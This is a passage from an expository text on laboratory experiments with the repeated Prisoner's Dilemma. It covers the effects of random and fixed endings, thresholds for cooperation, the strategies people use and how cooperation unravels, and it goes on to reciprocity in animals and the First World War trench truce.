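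Participants may also doubt that a match could go on indefinitely, as Reinhard Selten and colleagues objected in 1997. Their objection resembles Kavka's argument about known limits and, like it, is weak when the limit is remote. Dal Bó and Fréchette find no sign that cooperation falls towards the end of a session. But participants may not believe the exact value of w that the experimenter announces, since a server can crash. Comparisons between higher and lower values are therefore safer than tests of an exact threshold.

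The number of rounds a match happens to last can also affect cooperation in the next one. In the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, people were about six percentage points more likely to cooperate with their next partner after a match of 15 rounds than after one of 5, although the chance of another round had not changed. Most people seem to understand the probabilities fairly well. In one test, their average guesses for the length of a match were 1.96 and 3.81 rounds, when the correct means were 2 and 4. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that a minority misjudge the length, or that a long match teaches people how valuable cooperation can be.

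In *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared the usual method with three alternatives. In the first, people played in blocks of four rounds and learned only at the end of a block whether the match had already ended, and any rounds played after the ending did not count. The other two began with four guaranteed rounds, with payoffs shrinking by a quarter each round. In one, play then continued until a random ending. In the other, the players finished with a single round of a different game, which stood in for the rest of the match.

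The discount factor was 0.75 throughout. With T = 48, P = 20 and S = 12, cooperation was an equilibrium when the reward (R) was 40 but not when it was 24.

| Method | Cooperation in round 1, R = 40 | Cooperation in round 1, R = 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Random ending after each round | 75% | 20% |
| Random ending, announced in blocks | 61% | 18% |
| Shrinking payoffs, then a random ending | 53% | 25% |
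| Shrinking payoffs, then a final game | 68% | 18% |

All four methods showed the effect that theory predicts, but behaviour differed between them. Shrinking payoffs and a random ending give the same expected totals, yet people cooperated less when the payoffs shrank than when the match might stop. Matches that combined shrinking payoffs with a random ending also lasted longer, seven rounds on average instead of four, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of discounting. The block method had a smaller flaw in that cooperation rose slightly at the start of each new block, though this disappeared with practice.

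The final game had two equilibria, so the players could have used the better one to reward earlier cooperation, as Benoît and Krishna's theory allows. But with practice, their choices in the final game stopped depending on earlier play, and cooperation declined over the first four rounds, as it does before a known end. People therefore don't necessarily use an available reward or punishment.

### Early results and the effect of practice

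Roth and Murnighan had 121 people play the game at three values of w. First-round cooperation rose with w, but only from 19 to 36 percent. In 1983, in a larger experiment with 252 people and 12 versions of the game, Murnighan and Roth found less cooperation at the highest value of w than at the middle one.

Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), identified two problems with these experiments. Participants played against the experimenter, who used TFT or GRIM, rather than against each other. Their earnings were also not proportional to their points. The best player won a prize, so the aim was to outscore the others, which is the kind of envy Axelrod warned against.

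Lack of practice was probably just as important, since each person played only one match per condition. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 later studies, with 2,415 people and 157,170 choices, in which everyone played at least seven matches under the same conditions. They estimated what these people would have done with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs.

| First-round cooperation | w = 0.105 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.895 |
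|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan, 1978 | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Murnighan and Roth, 1983 | 18% | 37% | 29% |
| Later studies, first match | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Later studies, seventh match | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Later studies, fifteenth match | 20% | 50% | 81% |

In their first match, people in the later studies responded to w about as weakly as Roth and Murnighan's participants had. By the fifteenth, the gap in cooperation rates between the lowest and highest values of w had grown from about 14 percentage points to 61. People learned to defect when matches were usually short and to cooperate when they were usually long. Only some of the studies lasted 15 matches, so the last row is less certain, but the same trends were visible from the start.

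### Random endings against fixed lengths

A higher w also means more rounds on average, and people might cooperate more in longer matches even if they knew which round was the last. Dal Bó separated the effect of a random ending from the effect of match length in an experiment with 390 students. In half the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the match continued, with a probability of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, matches lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, the same as the expected lengths with the die.

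This comparison is well controlled because a player choosing between TFT and ALLD faces the same expected payoffs in fixed-length and random-ending matches. If X is the fixed or mean number of rounds, two TFT players expect RX points each, and ALLD expects T + (X − 1)P against TFT. The difference is that players can plan for a last round only when the length is fixed.

The table gives the percentage of players who cooperated, leaving out each group's first three matches.

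| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 9 | | | |
| Exactly one round | 10 | | | |
| w = 1/2 | 31 | 26 | 20 | 13 |
| Exactly two rounds | 13 | 7 | | |
| w = 3/4 | 46 | 41 | 39 | 35 |
| Exactly four rounds | 35 | 22 | 19 | 11 |

People cooperated about as often in the last round of a fixed-length match as in a single-round match. When each round had a 3/4 chance of being followed by another, 35 percent still cooperated in round 4. People in fixed-length matches also anticipated the ending, since they cooperated less from round 1 onwards than people in matches with a random ending.

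Match length still had its own effect. Compared with a single round, a random ending with a mean of four rounds raised first-round cooperation by 37 percentage points, and a fixed length of four rounds raised it by 24. A random ending with a mean of two rounds raised it by 22 points, and a fixed length of two rounds raised it by 3. The random ending therefore accounts for most of the increase when matches average two rounds and about a third of it when they average four.

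Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs to test an equilibrium threshold. Both had T = 100 and S = 10, but one had R = 65 and P = 35, and the other had R = 75 and P = 45. GRIM's threshold is 0.54 for the first set and 0.45 for the second, so GRIM is an equilibrium at w = 1/2 only with the second set. Both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds with the first set and 19 percent with the second. In theory, players can also take turns exploiting each other in equilibrium at this w, but only with the first set. They did so slightly more often with that set, but the evidence for this was weak.

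Other comparisons are less clear. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment by Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace that found no difference in average cooperation between known and random endings, though each person played only one match. In another experiment, in which people contributed to a public good, a random ending made contributions fall less over the match but did not raise them.

Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens used a more direct test, in which players chose one move in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. People were more likely to defect in the last round, and few cooperated then even when they knew the other player was cooperating. This suggests that most people who cooperated did so to influence later rounds rather than to return a favour.

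### When cooperation is a safe bet

GRIM's equilibrium threshold assumes that the other player is certain to reciprocate. In an experiment, a partner may just as well be planning to defect. Suppose a player thinks that the partner is equally likely to use ALLD or a reciprocal strategy such as TFT or GRIM. Reciprocating is then at least as good as always defecting when

$$\frac{R}{1-w}+\left(S+\frac{wP}{1-w}\right) \ge \left(T+\frac{wP}{1-w}\right)+\frac{P}{1-w}.$$

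The terms in wP cancel. Multiplying by 1 − w gives R − P ≥ (1 − w)(T − S), or

$$w \ge 1-\frac{R-P}{T-S}.$$

With Axelrod's payoffs, this threshold is 1 − 2/5 = 3/5, which corresponds to an average match of 2.5 rounds. Economists call cooperation *risk dominant* above it. The threshold is higher than GRIM's 1/2, but lower than the 2/3 that TFT needs for collective stability because the comparison leaves out players who alternate between defecting and cooperating. In the donation game, the risk-dominance threshold is 2c/(b + c), and the equilibrium threshold is c/b. For b = 3 and c = 1, these are 1/2 and 1/3.

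The sucker's payoff (S) affects this threshold but not GRIM's. If S fell from 0 to −5, GRIM would still be an equilibrium at w = 1/2, but cooperation would be a safe bet only from w = 4/5. Matthias Blonski, Peter Ockenfels and Giancarlo Spagnolo found in experiments that changing the sucker's payoff changes how much people cooperate, so GRIM's threshold cannot fully explain their behavior.

The same calculation works for beliefs other than 50-50. Cooperation has at least as high an expected payoff as defection when the probability of a reciprocal partner is at least TFT's tipping share in a randomly mixing population. With Axelrod's payoffs, this threshold falls from 1/2 at w = 0.6 to 1/17 at w = 0.9.

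In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) tested how well these thresholds predict behaviour. Each of their 266 students played between 23 and 77 matches, with the same value of w and the same reward in all of that student's matches. The other payoffs were always T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. The last two columns give first-round cooperation.

| w | Reward | Chance of a reciprocal partner needed | In the first match | In all matches |
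|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | no chance is enough | 34% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

Cooperation was an equilibrium in every condition except the one in the first row, and a safe bet in the three where the chance needed was below 50 percent. In those three, first-round cooperation rose from 47 percent early on to 71 percent after more than 110 rounds of play. It fell from 31 to 22 percent where cooperation was an equilibrium but not a safe bet, and from 29 to 6 percent where cooperation was not an equilibrium.

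Even where cooperation was a safe bet, it fell between the first and last matches in three of the nine sessions. One reason may be that people learn from whoever they happen to meet. In the pooled data, they were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate after a match in which their partner had opened with cooperation. With w = 1/2 and a reward of 48, the chance of meeting a cooperative partner had to be 38 percent for cooperation to be worthwhile, and the overall cooperation rate was 39 percent. When the two figures are this close, a few early encounters can move a group toward cooperation or defection.

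The pooled studies show the same pattern. By the seventh match, an average of 56 percent of people opened with cooperation where it was a safe bet, and 16 percent where it was not. Cooperation rates were high only when conditions were well above the safe-bet threshold. This requirement is stricter than Axelrod's, but long relationships meet it easily. At w = 0.9, a player with Axelrod's payoffs should cooperate even if 15 out of 17 partners always defect, but not if all of them do.

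Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) removed uncertainty about the partner by having people play against a robot that they knew would use GRIM. First-round cooperation rose strongly with the continuation probability. When people play each other, the uncertainty is partly about real differences between players. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players to predict their partners' moves. The predictions were generally accurate, and players expected behaviour to develop differently depending on whether the ending was known or random. But they disagreed considerably about which strategies their partners were using.

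Personality seems to matter less than these beliefs. In games where cooperation is an equilibrium, Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey found no reliable link between cooperation and risk aversion, altruism, gender or training in economics. Altruism did predict cooperation in an experiment where cooperation was not an equilibrium. In another study, people who scored high on an intelligence test learned to cooperate when w was high, while people with lower scores did not, though the two groups started out alike.

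### The strategies people use

Strategies are hard to identify from people's moves. If two players cooperate in every round, either could be using ALLC, TFT or GRIM, because neither has had anything to punish. Some researchers therefore estimate which mixture of strategies best fits a person's moves over many matches, allowing for occasional mistakes. Others ask participants to choose a complete plan in advance. Tests that used both methods found similar results.

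The table shows the plans that people chose in an experiment described in the survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette. The payoffs are the same as in the case above with a reward of 32, so GRIM's threshold is 0.72 and the safe-bet threshold is 0.82.

| w | ALLD | GRIM | TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 6% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 47% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 17% | 39% |
| 0.95 | 22% | 6% | 25% |

Constant defection lost most of its popularity only once w was above the safe-bet threshold, although cooperation was already an equilibrium at w = 0.75. (The figures for 0.95 come from only 36 people, so the fall in TFT between the last two rows may not mean much.)

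ALLD, GRIM and TFT together made up the majority of strategies in 15 of 17 conditions from several experiments. ALLC was usually rare, and win-stay, lose-shift was never common, although it did well in some evolutionary simulations. People punish defection, as the theory requires. But many use TFT, which is not subgame perfect, so they don't seem to limit themselves to punishments that would be worth carrying out.

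Yves Breitmoser disputed this picture in 2015, arguing that most players with experience choose their moves partly at random after the first round. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that, once people have played four matches, five simple strategies (the three above, ALLC and suspicious tit for tat) account for 84 percent of play in matches of more than one round, with no allowance for mistakes. But many strategies predict the same moves in short matches, so a perfect fit is weaker evidence than it seems.

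People also adapt to noisy games, in which moves can go wrong. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber found in 2012 that players in these games became slower to punish and quicker to forgive. In models of noisy games, the same change helps players do better.

### How slowly cooperation unravels before a known end

Theories of games with a known ending allow for cooperation that breaks down near the last round, but earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether practice makes it break down sooner. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) explained these conflicting results by reanalysing five earlier experiments and running a new one. In the new experiment, people played 20 or 30 matches of either four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation easier or harder.

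At first, many people switched back and forth between cooperation and defection. With practice, they settled on *threshold strategies*, in which a player cooperates up to a planned round, as long as the other player does too, and then defects. This reduced early defections, so average cooperation could rise even while people who had already established cooperation were learning to defect earlier.

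In the eight-round matches with easier payoffs, the round in which cooperation most often broke down after a cooperative start moved earlier slowly, by about one round every ten matches. At the end of the session, close to 90 percent of players still cooperated in the first round. In the four-round matches with harder payoffs, first-round cooperation quickly fell to about 20 percent.

Extra rounds seem to encourage cooperation by making it more valuable, rather than by making it harder for people to reason back from the ending. To test this, Embrey and colleagues made cooperation almost equally risky in two conditions, one with eight rounds and payoffs less favorable to cooperation, the other with four rounds and more favorable payoffs. In both, cooperation earned more than ALLD if the chance of meeting a GRIM player was above roughly 40 percent. First-round cooperation was similar in the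 two conditions, mostly between 40 and 60 percent, even though one had twice as many rounds.

Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each player and simulated up to 1,000 matches to see what would happen with more practice. With eight rounds and payoffs more favourable to cooperation, some cooperation survived in the early rounds but was still declining slowly. When the same simulated players faced less favourable payoffs, cooperation fell below 10 percent in fewer than 50 matches. How fast cooperation unravelled therefore depended mainly on the payoffs, not on how the players learned.

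A much longer experiment suggests that unravelling can stop. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports on 94 people who played up to 400 ten-round matches over 20 weekdays. For several days, the first defection in a match came earlier and earlier, but this shift levelled off after about a week. Around 40 percent of the players were what the study calls resilient cooperators. They may give selfish players a reason to cooperate too, as in Kreps and colleagues' model.

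Earlier experience also affects cooperation. Cheng and Zhao (2025), in *Fostering cooperation through continuous time experience in finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, had some people play first in continuous time instead of separate rounds. These people later cooperated more in ordinary matches with a known end. Starting with ordinary matches did not reduce cooperation in the continuous version.

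### Blue jays, bats and the argument over animal reciprocity

Animals may meet the same partners often and still care little about later rewards. If another round follows with probability 0.95, but food in the next round is worth half as much to an animal as food now, the combined discount factor is 0.475. With Axelrod's payoffs, a discount factor of 0.475 is too low for even GRIM to sustain cooperation.

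David Stephens, Colleen McLinn and Jeffrey Stevens tested this explanation in 2002 with captive blue jays that played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for food. In some conditions a jay could eat after each round. In others the food accumulated over several rounds before the bird could reach it, so defecting brought no immediate meal. The researchers also varied whether the partner reciprocated. Cooperation stayed high only when the food accumulated and the partner reciprocated.

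The result supports the theory's claim that reciprocity works only if the future matters enough, and it may explain why earlier experiments with animals found so little cooperation. But the researchers changed how much the jays valued later food, not how likely they were to meet the same partner again, so the result is indirect evidence about w.

Vampire bats are the best-known case of apparent reciprocity in the wild. They can starve after a few nights without a meal, and a bat that has fed will sometimes regurgitate blood for one that has not. Gerald Wilkinson reported in 1984 that bats shared with frequent roostmates as well as with relatives. Since bats in a colony often stay together for years, they have many chances to return a favour.

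Sceptics think that such cases are rare or have other explanations. Peter Hammerstein asked in 2003 why biologists had found so few convincing examples after three decades of theory. Stevens and Marc Hauser argued in 2004 that reciprocity requires patience, memory and a sense of quantity that most animals lack. Tim Clutton-Brock argued in 2009 that many supposed examples could be animals helping relatives or cooperating in ways that benefit both immediately, neither of which would be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

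Gerald Carter and Wilkinson answered some of these doubts in 2013 by repeatedly withholding food from captive bats and recording which others fed them. The amount of food a bat had received from another predicted how much it gave back far better than relatedness did. In a later experiment, Carter and colleagues housed unfamiliar bats together and found that they groomed each other before they began sharing food, which resembles testing a partner with small favours first. Claudia Rutte and Michael Taborsky found that rats also pulled food more readily towards a partner that had previously helped them.

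Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Carter has argued that sceptics often look for strict scorekeeping, as in tit for tat, while others count any help that depends on help received. Studies of bats and rats provide good evidence of reciprocity in the broader sense. They provide much weaker evidence for Axelrod's prediction that animals help less when they are less likely to meet again, because they did not test it.

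### Was trench warfare a Prisoner's Dilemma?

Axelrod's best-known human example is the restraint between opposing soldiers in the First World War, which he took from the sociologist Tony Ashworth's history of the trenches. The same small units faced each other for long periods, and both sides preferred mutual restraint to mutual shelling. Axelrod assumed that each side would still gain by shooting while the other held back, since weakening the enemy would help in a later battle. The statistician Andrew Gelman disputed this in 2008, arguing that a soldier gained little from firing and risked attracting fire, so holding back could be the better choice even without considering future rounds. The soldiers would then have had no dilemma, and their commanders would have had to make them fight. Ashworth's evidence of retaliation fits reciprocity, as does Axelrod's report that units leaving the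 line told their replacements about the local understandings. But threats of retaliation could also have kept the peace if the commanders alone wanted an attack. The case shows that enemies who face each other for a long time can settle into mutual restraint, but not that they had to overcome a Prisoner's Dilemma to do so.
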